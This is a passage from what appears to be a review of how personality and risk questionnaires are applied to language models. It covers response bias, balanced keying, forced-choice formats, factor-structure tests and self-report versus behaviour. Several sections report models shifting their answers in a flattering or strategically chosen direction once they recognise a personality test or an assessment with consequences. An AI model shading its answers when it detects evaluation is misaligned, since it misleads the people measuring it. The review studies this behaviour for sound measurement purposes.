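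The researchers repeated the analysis in ten setups that varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted the answer and which end of the scale came first. The correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the correlation either, because leaving out the reverse-keyed IPIP items that contain a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse averages by at most .08.

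A high alpha from a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire is therefore poor evidence that models differ in the trait. This problem affects the alphas published for default models more than those reported by Serapio-García and colleagues, whose respondents were characters with different personalities and whose main inventory has nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items.

### The same problem in choices between gambles

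Behavioural tasks are subject to response bias too. Psychologists often measure risk preference by asking people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble. If the riskier gamble is always option B, a model that always picks B will look like a risk-taker. The counterpart of reverse keying is to make the riskier gamble option A in half the problems. When Meyer and colleagues did this, the behavioural tasks showed the same pattern as the questionnaires, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one task.

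However, the main analysis included only three choice tasks, and one has a design problem. In that task, the position of the riskier option depends on whether the gambles involve gains or losses. Many people avoid risks when they stand to gain but take them when they stand to lose. A model with this coherent preference would choose the same letter throughout and appear biased toward that letter.

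The researchers also calculated separate profiles from the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The two profiles differed clearly in most models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and they differed more for risk than for personality. Someone could therefore make a model look cautious or reckless by choosing which items to use.

### How far the result extends

The ten proprietary models provide the weakest evidence, although they are closest to the chatbots most people use. Their forward and reverse averages also correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open models. Ten models are too few for a separate statistical test, and these were tested only in the standard setup. Half of the whole panel had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Different sizes of the same model count as separate respondents, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

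Because the temperature was zero, each model gave only its most probable answers, even when another answer was almost as likely. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sampling would change the result much, given the size of the effect, but they did not test this. They also did not test base models, models with personas, or topics other than personality and risk.

They conclude that the profiles are artefacts of the instruments and not properties of the models, but the second claim is too strong. Their own checks show that a model's bias keeps its direction and size within one inventory, so the bias is a property of the model, though not the trait the scale is supposed to measure. The bias carried over less well from questionnaires to behavioural tasks, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

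Some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones. The cause is unknown, but this difference doesn't fit the idea that models learn a general habit of agreeing from training on people's preferences.

### Why social desirability looks like a trait

Suppose that a model rates every agreeableness item as a kind person would, because those answers look good. It gives high ratings to "Love to help others" and low ratings to statements about insulting people. A respondent who really was kind would do the same. If *s* is the amount by which the wish to look good raises the apparent trait, the two averages become

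$$F = \theta + s + b \qquad\qquad R = 2m - \theta - s + b$$

Adding half their difference to the midpoint now gives θ + *s*, and the bias estimate is still *b*. If the model from the earlier example had an *s* of 0.8 on agreeableness, its trait estimate would rise from 3.2 to 4.0, and balanced keying would not reveal the error. For neuroticism, *s* is negative because calm people make a better impression than anxious ones.

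This is why social desirability appears as trait variance in the analysis by Meyer and colleagues, as they point out, but only to the extent that models differ in it. If training makes every model describe itself as 0.8 points kinder than it is, the averages rise but the variance between models stays the same. The share of trait variance can therefore be low even if social desirability has a strong effect common to all models.

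### Scores that shift when a model recognises the test

The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* under a slightly different title. They gave a 100-item Big Five inventory to eight models, all of them now old, and varied how many questions they put into each prompt. Each batch started a new conversation. GPT-4's scores changed as follows:

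| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. When the batch grew from one question to ten, the other models' scores moved the same way, by amounts ranging from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 0.98 for Llama 3. Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the temperature made little difference.

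Salecha and colleagues think that the models adjust their answers once they recognise a personality test. Given five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, its scores shifted about as much with one question as they had with five. This second result is the better evidence, because the model had no earlier items to imitate.

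The experiment shows that context moves the scores in a flattering direction, but it doesn't establish which set of scores is more accurate. The one-question scores are mostly near 3. They might describe the model accurately, or the model might give noncommittal answers when it has no context.

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether acquiescence could explain the shift. GPT-4's average change was 0.76 points when every item was worded in the forward direction and 0.37 when every item was reversed. If a growing tendency to agree had caused this difference, the original mix of items should have produced a change between those two values, but it produced one of 0.81. The negations in the reversed items are a more likely reason for the smaller shift. Rewriting a whole inventory in the negative is therefore not a good remedy, although it was the only change in the study that reduced the effect.

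### Newer models and the trend over time

Newer models still give flattering answers. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 took the BFI 20 times and averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness (people averaged 3.55), 4.27 on agreeableness (3.66) and 2.11 on neuroticism (3.04). Its extraversion was slightly below the human average. A general habit of agreeing can't explain the low neuroticism score, since agreeing with most of the BFI's neuroticism items raises the score. But these scores alone don't prove a social desirability bias. Developers train chatbots to be patient and careful, so part of the profile may be accurate.

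Cadei and Internò collected published scores for 31 models released between 2019 and 2025. They combined the scores on the five traits into a desirability score from 0 to 1, which rose by 0.047 a year. They attribute the increase to a feedback loop in which models learn from text and ratings that already favour agreeable answers.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that models learned to answer the questions. A model that answers at random, or always at the midpoint, gets exactly 0.5 on this score, and the fitted line starts at 0.488. The early base models often gave answers unrelated to the items, so the line would rise as answers became relevant, even if the models' underlying tendency to choose desirable answers stayed constant. The scores also come from several tests. Cadei and Internò count extraversion as undesirable, whereas Salecha and colleagues count it as desirable.

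### Telling a model to fake

Asking a model to make a good impression can change its personality scores. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, adapted this method from research on job applicants. They created 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families answer as each one. One prompt asked for honest answers, and the other asked for answers that would give "a really good impression". On ordinary rating scales, the second prompt shifted scores in the desirable direction for all five traits in all nine models. The shifts were about as large as those seen in people given the same kind of instruction.

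The method measures susceptibility, because the difference between the two conditions excludes any flattery already in the "honest" answers. A model that describes itself as nearly perfect in the "honest" condition would show a small effect, since its answers have little room to become more flattering. The random personas in this study reduce that problem, but it would matter a great deal in a test of a default model.

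*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would answer to make themselves look better or worse. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered about 1,000 scenario items for each of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The baseline prompt included a promise that nobody would judge the answers. Other prompts described an assessment and its consequences, with no instructions on how to respond. Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores when the assessment was for a job at a psychological treatment centre, and most raised them when it was for a senior management job that involved decisions harming employees. Prompts about court proceedings had weaker and less consistent effects, and psychopathy scores varied more from model to model.

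In a further experiment, the models were told to project "a ruthless strategic profile", and Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. This mainly shows that they can follow an instruction to play a ruthless character. The smaller shifts without an instruction are more relevant to ordinary testing, because a tester might create the same pressure by accident, for example by mentioning that the answers will decide whether the model is suitable for release. These shifts also show that replacing self-report items with scenarios doesn't prevent flattering answers.

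### Balanced keying and its cost

Balanced keying, or equal weighting that has the same effect, is the easiest remedy for response bias. Testers should also report the bias estimate next to the trait estimate.

Balancing removes the bias from the average score, but it can't make the score measure a trait if the answers don't reflect one. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the models' answers had almost no consistency left on the balanced instruments. A tester who finds the same should report that the inventory doesn't distinguish the models.

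Meyer and colleagues suggest another method that nobody had yet tested, which is to reverse the answer scale for half of the items. A model that tends to answer "4" would then agree with half of the items and disagree with the rest, so its habit would cancel out. Reversing the scale for every item did not help in their experiments. The proposed method should correct for a preference for a particular digit or position, but not for a tendency to choose "accurate" wherever it appears, so items with reversed content would still be necessary.

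### Choosing between equally flattering statements

In a forced-choice test, the respondent compares statements instead of rating each one. A test might pair "Am always prepared", which measures conscientiousness, with "Have a vivid imagination", which measures openness. Both sound good, so a respondent who wants to impress has no obvious choice. Because there is no agreement scale, a habit of agreeing can't affect the answers.

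Okada and colleagues built such a test with 30 pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first rated the desirability of 98 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. An optimisation program then paired statements about different traits whose ratings differed by no more than 0.18 points. The models indicated on a seven-point scale which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much. With this format, the instruction to fake produced a significant shift in only 4 of the 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with all 45 on the rating-scale test.

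The forced-choice scores matched the assigned profiles somewhat less closely than the rating-scale scores did, though the correlation was at least .50 for most models. The comparison is slightly unfair to forced choice, because it provided 30 answers and the rating scale provided 60. The study tested both formats with personas, so it doesn't show which one describes a default model more accurately.

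Forced choice has a scoring problem that rating scales don't. If all statements are forward-keyed and equally informative, the choice between the two in the example depends only on the difference between conscientiousness and openness:

$$\theta_C - \theta_O$$

When a question asks which of two statements fits better, adding a point to both traits leaves the answer unchanged. A model that is high on every trait would therefore give the same answers as one that is low on every trait. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, meaning they compare traits within one respondent but not between respondents. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 human samples, found that this problem is much worse in some tests than in others.

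Pairing a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one helps reveal absolute trait levels, because the choice then depends on the sum of the two traits. Okada and colleagues combined such pairs with an item response model, which estimates how strongly each statement reflects its trait and treats a choice as the difference between two such values. But forward-keyed statements usually sound better than reverse-keyed ones, so these pairs are the hardest to match for desirability. Estimating the item values also takes many respondents, so someone testing one default model would have to take them from a study of personas or people.

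*Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2023) reports simulations in which forced-choice tests with many items and mixed keying recovered the same information as rating scales, including social desirability. This doesn't contradict the result with closely matched pairs, but it means forced choice alone doesn't protect against socially desirable answering.

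Forced choice also doesn't guarantee consistent answers. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the IPIP-NEO-120 into blocks of three statements and had six models rank the statements in each block. They report consistency between 0.78 and 0.93 for rankings and between 0.33 and 0.85 for ratings, and conclude that forced choice is more reliable. But the two ranges measure different things. The ranking measure is how often a model ranks two statements the same way when they are presented in a different order, and random rankings would score about 0.66. The rating measure compares forward-keyed scores with recoded reverse-keyed scores, and random ratings would score close to 1.

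The second index is also useful because the gap it measures is twice the response bias. The published values imply that the average gap between the two half-scores, on a seven-point scale, was 1.9 points for GPT-4o, 2.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are old, but the figures come from a different research group and agree with the findings of Meyer and colleagues.

In a forced-choice test, a model may also prefer whichever statement comes first. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values, cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another.

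Li, Shi and colleagues controlled for order effects by presenting every block in all six possible orders. A tester who uses pairs should at least present each pair in both orders.

The answer format doesn't always matter. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios, either choosing one of three ways to handle an emotional situation or rating all three. The links between the characters' traits and their strategies were largely the same with both formats.

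Another option is to reword the items so that neither answer looks much better. In *Social desirability in personality inventories* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2013), undergraduates rewrote existing items in more neutral language. The new items were less desirable and largely preserved the reliability and five-factor structure of the originals, though the researchers call the method "no miracle cure". These results come from people, and a model may recognise the more desirable answer even when the item is worded neutrally.

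### Estimating the bias directly

A tester can also include the bias in the statistical model. The two formulas for θ and *b* are the simplest version. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, used a fuller one on a different kind of data. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how pleasant or how concrete they are, with five repetitions. The researchers split each rating into parts:

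$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}$$

For word *i*, model *j* and repetition *k*, μ is the overall average, τ is the word's effect shared across models, β is the model's general tendency to rate high or low, ι is the effect specific to that model and word, and ε is noise. Repeating the ratings makes it possible to separate ι from ε.

On average, ι accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance, ranging from 4.8 per cent for pleasantness to 34.0 per cent for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. A model's deviations on one quality were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than from other models' deviations. So models differ in ways that a constant leaning can't explain, even though personality inventories mostly don't detect these differences.

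The 16.9 per cent may still include some habits of answering. The equation removes only a constant shift, so a model that uses the ends of the scale more than other models do would also contribute to ι. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict anything a model does.

Statistical modelling can't make up for a badly designed inventory. If every item is forward-keyed, the ratings reflect only the sum of the trait and the tendency to agree, θ + *b*, and no analysis of those ratings can separate the two. Social desirability, *s*, is harder to isolate, because even balanced items give only θ + *s*. Separating the trait from social desirability requires evidence from outside the questionnaire, such as a record of how the model behaves.

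## Checking whether models differ along the five human traits

Big Five inventories measure five ways people differ. Even if a tester has dealt with response bias and flattery, trait scores are useful for comparing language models only if models differ in roughly the same five ways. Researchers have tested this by comparing the structure of models' answers with that of people's answers.

### Carrying a test over to a new population

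A test that works in one group of people can mislead in another. Suppose an extraversion item asks how often someone goes out for drinks. In a country where few people drink alcohol, sociable people will answer "rarely", and the whole population will look introverted. Before comparing two groups, psychologists therefore check for measurement invariance, which means that the relation between the trait and the answers is the same in both. They usually describe that relation with the equation

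$$x_{ij} = \nu_j + \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *x* is respondent *i*'s rating of item *j*, θ is the trait level and ε is noise. The intercept ν is the expected rating at a trait level of zero, and the loading λ is how much the rating rises with each unit of the trait.

The weakest form of invariance requires only that the same items belong to the same factors in both groups. If the loadings are also equal (metric invariance), researchers can compare how the trait relates to other things in the two groups. To compare averages, they need equal intercepts as well (scalar invariance). The item about drinks lacks scalar invariance because its intercept is lower in one country. The claim that a chatbot is more agreeable than the average person is a comparison of averages, so it requires scalar invariance between people and language models.

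Confirmatory factor analysis tests the weakest form. The researcher specifies which items reflect which factor and sets all other loadings to zero. A program then estimates the remaining loadings and calculates the correlations they imply between items. If "outgoing" has a standardised loading of .8 on extraversion and "quiet" has one of −.7, the two items should correlate at −.56. If they correlate at +.30 in the data, the proposed structure fits badly. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least .95. Testing for equal loadings and intercepts makes sense only if the structure fits each group separately.

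### Three models playing a hundred characters

Dorner, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, ran two experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, all now old. In one, they gave the default models the IPIP-50 and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. For each respondent, they subtracted the average of the recoded reverse-keyed items from the average of the forward-keyed items. The result is twice the response bias in the equations that Meyer and colleagues later used. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, which means the models often agreed both that they had a trait and that they had its opposite. Only the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scores were statistically significant, since about one person in nine agrees as indiscriminately as GPT-4 did.

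In the other experiment, each model answered the BFI-2 as 100 different characters from PersonaChat, the dataset that Serapio-García and colleagues also used. Dorner and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted sums of the items that capture as much of the variation in the answers as possible. In people, the BFI-2 gives five components, each consisting mainly of one trait's items, with opposite signs for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. None of the three models produced this pattern. Only GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, and it did so to a limited extent.

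Dorner and colleagues extended this work in *Challenging the validity of personality tests for large language models*, first posted in 2023 and published in 2025 with Tom Sühr as first author. The longer paper uses confirmatory factor analysis to test four structures: a single factor for all of a trait's items, each trait divided into its three facets, the facets plus a factor for acquiescence, and all five traits at once. The table omits the third structure and gives the CFI for the others when the models could see their earlier answers.

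| Respondents | Alpha | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | Five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.94 | .49 | .61 | .32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| People | 0.87 | .79 | .90 | .71 |

Llama 2 has the highest alpha but some of the worst fit, so a tester who reported only alpha would have called its answers excellent. But human answers miss the .95 threshold for fit in every column, and with one factor per trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as well. People and the models differ when the structure is more realistic. Dividing the traits into facets improves the fit for people, and adding a factor for acquiescence makes it acceptable or nearly so. With that factor, the program could not find a solution for any of the models.

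Some of the models' poor fit may come from the experiment's design. A hundred characters is a small sample for 60 items, and small samples tend to make any structure look worse. The researchers also recorded a 3 whenever GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave no valid answer. The human figure for all five traits together comes from a different inventory, the IPIP-50. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these three models did not reproduce the human structure on the BFI-2, but only a rough measure of how far they were from it.

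### Repeated runs of one model

In the studies with personas, the differences between respondents come from the characters described. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, instead treated repeated runs of a model without personas as a population. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, with temperatures between 0 and 1. The questionnaires were a 60-item version of the HEXACO inventory and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which has 42 items on traits such as psychopathy and sadistic cruelty.

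People's answers mostly followed the expected HEXACO structure. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common for any factor to account for them. On the HEXACO, the confirmatory factor analysis of GPT-4's answers did not reach a solution, and the one for GPT-3.5 Turbo gave impossible correlations, above 1.0, between factors.

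The researchers then derived the factors from the data alone. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits. The runs apparently differed more in how the model handled reversed statements than in how sociable or honest it rated itself. A few small factors in GPT-4's answers did make sense. Peereboom and colleagues repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures, with 401 new runs at each, and found no sensible overall structure at any of them.

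A tester who looked only at average scores might have called GPT-3.5 Turbo unsafe, because it scored significantly higher than people on sadistic cruelty and "entitlement rage". But in its runs, honesty and humility correlated at about +.40 with all four dark traits, while in people the correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, at −.22 to −.24, so a tester who checked only these could have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4.

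Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in language models, but their design can't show this, because a model might be more like one person than like a population. If one person fills in a questionnaire 400 times, the differences between the forms reflect moods, slips and changes of mind, and there is no reason to expect them to follow the five or six factors along which people differ. The researchers acknowledge the problem but reply that honesty should still correlate negatively with the dark traits. This reply is weak, because correlations between people don't determine how one person's answers vary. The study does show that variation between runs doesn't have the structure of human personality, so many runs can't substitute for a sample of different models.

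### Comparing 244 default models

A direct test treats each model as one respondent. In the largest such test so far, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026, *Personality Without Persons?*) tested 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items are relevant to each trait and cover it adequately for the respondents being tested. Items in their original human wording did not reach sufficient content validity for language models, but adapted items could.

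The researchers then gave the inventory that did best to all 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. If the overall standard deviation of the scores is 1 point, the standard deviation between models is about 0.17 points, and rewording a prompt can easily move a score by more than that.

Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. At .92, one trait accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in another, so measuring both adds little. In people, the Big Five correlate only weakly. The models are not fully independent, because there are about five to a family and models in the same family share much of their training. But even with only 49 independent respondents, the 95 per cent confidence interval around .92 would run from .86 to .95, so chance and similarity within families don't explain the merger.

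Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the comparison suggests that tuning moves scores in the socially desirable direction. That shift alone could produce much of the merger. Suppose half the models in a sample are base models and half are tuned, tuning raises each of four traits by 0.5 points, and models otherwise differ independently on each trait with a standard deviation of 0.1. The four traits will then correlate at about .86, solely because of the tuning. Repeating the analysis with only tuned models would show how much this matters.

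The human structure was still missing in the best inventory available, even though its items had been adapted for models, so items about parties and messy rooms are probably not the main cause of the failure. The result also fits the finding by Meyer and colleagues that models differ little once response bias is removed.

Models can have recognisable ways of answering that the Big Five describe badly, even when their trait scores differ little. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers that could usually tell nine models apart by their ratings. A classifier can use small, consistent differences on individual items, but averaging the items into five trait scores can hide them.

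### What default models do differ in

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* studied what separates models by giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time. The questionnaires covered personality, emotions, values, thinking styles, relationships and well-being. The study calculated one score per model for each questionnaire, using weights derived from the models' own answers instead of the human scoring key.

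The first component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the next two explained 12.0 and 6.8 per cent. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, chance alone would produce a first component explaining about 8 per cent. The HEXACO score and the score from a questionnaire about difficulties in controlling emotions both correlated at .93 with the first component, and the score from a mindfulness questionnaire correlated at .94. Three questionnaires meant to measure quite different things therefore ranked the models in nearly the same order.

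Each questionnaire's score measures only the direction in which the models differed most, which makes a common dimension easier to find. The score leaves out everything else the questionnaire might distinguish, including most of the HEXACO's six traits. The component accounts for 47.1 per cent of the variance in the 45 summary scores, but it would account for less of the variance in the individual answers.

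The researchers call this component the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model describes itself as having feelings, sensations and an inner life. When they told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about some items, including those on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The component correlated at .86 with a score built from the items on which disagreement fell. This suggests the models differed partly in whether they answered as if the questions applied to them. A general tendency to give higher ratings may also have contributed, since the score is a weighted average of ratings.

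Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis then rated the meaning of the items. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life (standardised coefficient of .23), and models low on it tended to agree more with items that make the respondent look good, which was the stronger link (−.41). Together, six rated properties explained 22.1 per cent of the differences between items in how closely they followed the component, so most of its meaning is still unclear.

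Models from the same company can be far apart on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Two such models could rate an item like "I feel comfortable around people" differently only because one answers as if it has feelings and the other doesn't. Their scores for extraversion, empathy, mindfulness and well-being would then differ too.

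Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) found evidence of a more human-like structure in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*. They turned questionnaires on anxiety, depression and sense of coherence (a feeling that life is understandable and manageable) into tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. They report that 88 public models showed these constructs, with correlations similar to those in people. This is limited evidence for the Big Five, because anxiety and depression would also correlate if models differed in only one trait, such as how readily they accept gloomy statements.

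### How good validity and a failed structure can both be true

The studies used different respondents, which explains most of the apparent contradiction between these results and the high validity coefficients that Serapio-García and colleagues obtained with simulated respondents.

| Study | One respondent is | What differs between respondents | Structure of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | One model under one of 1,250 prompts | The character and the prompt wording | Over 72% of items on the expected factor in the two best models |
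| Dorner and colleagues | One model under one of 100 prompts | The character | Five traits not separate |
| Peereboom and colleagues | One run of one model | Sampling and temperature | Mostly arbitrary |
| Zierahn and colleagues | One of 244 models | Training, size and developer | Four traits merged |
| *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* | One of 50 models | Training, size and developer | One component dominant |

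A study with simulated respondents gives the same model different profiles, so the model's own trait levels do not affect the correlations between traits. Those correlations come from the profiles and from what the model has learned about which traits go together in people. A study of default models uses no profiles, so its correlations come from the trait levels that training has given each model, and they need not match the correlations from simulated respondents.

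In typing, for example, speed and errors correlate negatively between people but positively within a person. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when they speed up.

A model can keep extraversion and conscientiousness separate when it plays a shy accountant and a disorganised salesman, because it has learned what such people are like. When models answer without a persona, the training that makes chatbots warm may also make them sound diligent and calm, so that these traits rise together from one model to another. A test can therefore show a high convergent correlation across simulated respondents even if the models themselves show almost no Big Five differences.

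This doesn't explain why Dorner and colleagues also got poor results with personas. They suggest that the 300-item IPIP-NEO may be more reliable than the BFI-2, or that Google's PaLM models may have been better at simulating a range of people. The two studies also applied different tests, and a model can pass the convergent check even when many items don't group as expected. Anyone who uses personas should therefore check the factor structure for their particular model and inventory, preferably with a few hundred distinct characters.

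### Whether models have a personality to measure

Some researchers object to the whole enterprise on conceptual grounds. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, a position paper that preceded their study of 244 models, list six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits. They then review the evidence on language models for each:

| Characteristic of a trait | Evidence on language models, according to the paper |
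|---|---|
| Is an internal factor | Mixed: some coherent patterns of answers, but large changes with the test format |
| Is stable over time | Scarce and conflicting |
| Is consistent across situations | Scores change with the prompt, the assigned character and the conversation partner |
| Distinguishes individuals | Most models share one socially desirable profile |
| Influences behaviour | Mixed: assigned traits affect some tasks, but self-reports often fail to predict behaviour |
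| Summarises behaviour well | Words and items made for people fit models poorly |

They conclude that models fully meet none of the six, and that the tests therefore don't measure anything equivalent to human personality.

This argument is stronger for some rows than for others. Scarce evidence about stability over time is a reason to collect more, and Shao and colleagues have since found that most models answer consistently when the prompt stays the same. The paper also counts a model's ability to adopt an assigned character as inconsistency, but people can also answer as someone else when asked, and we don't conclude from this that they have no personality. "Fully met" is also a demanding standard, because human traits only weakly predict single actions.

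The objection about individual differences is harder to answer. Psychologists derived the Big Five from differences between people, so if default models barely differ in the same ways, the five traits have little to describe. In their position paper, Zierahn and colleagues had to rely on other people's studies for this point, most of them about average profiles. Their later study supports it with direct measurements.

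The usual reply is that "synthetic personality", Serapio-García and colleagues' term, refers only to a pattern in a model's outputs. It doesn't imply feelings, a self or an inner cause of the kind psychologists assume in people. On this view, it doesn't matter that a model has never been to a party, as long as readers recognise its text as outgoing.

The reply answers the demand for internal factors but not most of the other objections. To say that a default model's pattern includes a certain level of extraversion, a researcher still has to show that the relevant answers go together, that they distinguish this model from others, and that they have some connection with how it writes or acts. Readers will also bring expectations about "extraversion" from research on people, such as that the respondent will talk more, even if the trait is called "synthetic." The reply works much better for assigned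 characters, because their pattern is what the designer asked for.

A second defence is that factor structure matters less than critics think. Revelle (2024), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, complains that psychologists studying people tend to treat statistical factors as real without examining whether they are useful. By that standard, a score that predicts something could be useful even if its items don't form a clean factor. But this defence rests entirely on prediction, so a tester who adopts it can't rely on decades of research about what the five traits mean in people.

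The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zierahn and colleagues accept that the tests may capture changeable patterns that matter when people work with chatbots, and that the trait names could serve as a shared vocabulary for these patterns. To find stable differences between models, they propose looking for other dimensions, such as how strictly a model follows instructions, how readily it adapts and its writing style. One group has already derived five factors from items written specifically for language models. Any new dimension would have to pass the same checks of retest reliability, consistency across situations and measurement invariance.

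## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they do

Even if models' answers don't follow the five human traits, a questionnaire score would be useful if it predicted what a model does. Since 2024 several research groups have tested this by comparing models' self-descriptions with their choices, conversations and advice. Most found that the questionnaire answers predicted behaviour poorly or not at all. How much each result means depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

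### Designing the comparison

The trait should predict the behaviour being tested, and researchers should state the expected direction before they see any results. In people, for example, better self-control goes with taking fewer risks. The task must also allow models to behave differently from one another. If every model answers a friendly question in a friendly way, agreeableness scores can't correlate with the answers, however accurate the scores are.

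The questionnaire and the behavioural task should be run in separate contexts, because the model may act in line with its earlier ratings if they are still in the context. Whoever scores the behaviour shouldn't know the questionnaire scores. The task shouldn't be another self-rating, because common method bias could then produce the correlation.

Researchers can compare self-reports with behavior across models or within one model. Across models, they test whether those that describe themselves as cautious also refuse more requests, counting each model as one respondent. Anyone choosing between models needs this kind of evidence, but few studies include enough models to provide it. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be statistically significant.

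Researchers can check whether the statements a single model agrees with match the actions it chooses. This produces many data points, but a high correlation may mean little. Most respondents agree with kind statements and choose kind actions, so one model's ratings might correlate just as well with another model's choices. Calculating that correlation between models gives a useful baseline.

Measures of behaviour are often noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

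$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here *r*ₓᵧ is the observed correlation between self-report and behaviour, and *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures. To estimate the reliability of behaviour ratings, a researcher can split each model's ratings into random halves and correlate the halves across models. If the halves correlate at *h*, the reliability of the full set is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). For example, if *h* is .25, the full set has a reliability of .40. If the questionnaire has a reliability of .95, the correction then raises an observed correlation of .25 to .25/√(.95 × .40), or .41.

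The correction multiplies the correlation and the width of its confidence interval by the same factor, so the result becomes larger but no more certain. A correlation of zero stays at zero. It also corrects only for random error, so it can't help if raters systematically mistake long answers for helpful ones.

### Three early comparisons

*Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (Ai, He and colleagues, 2024) matched 180 questionnaire statements with everyday scenarios. Sixteen people supplied situations from their own lives, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it. Only five of the 12 models tested gave valid and reliable answers. The rank correlation between their ratings of the statements and their choices in the scenarios averaged .22, compared with .78 for 16 people. GPT-4 reached .56, below the lowest human value of .66.

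However, the models only rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, which action applied to them. The study therefore compared two kinds of self-description, and a model could act differently when a user brought it the same problem. The correlations across statements also partly reflect how well respondents recognise desirable answers, which may have helped both GPT-4 and the people.

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li and colleagues compared BFI scores with open-ended answers to five short scenarios (vignettes). GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B rated the traits expressed in those answers from 1 to 5. The best-known mismatch is Mixtral 8x7B's extraversion, which was 2 on the BFI and 5 on the vignette. With so few vignettes, one unusual scenario could produce such a mismatch. The two judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of .86 (1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show that people would have agreed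 with them.

The third study, *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used real conversations. The researchers created 500 chatbots from GPT-4o by combining 100 personality descriptions with five tasks, including job interviews and travel planning. Each description set one trait to an extreme with adjectives such as "extremely kind". Then 500 people each talked to one chatbot and rated its personality on a 15-item version of the BFI-2.

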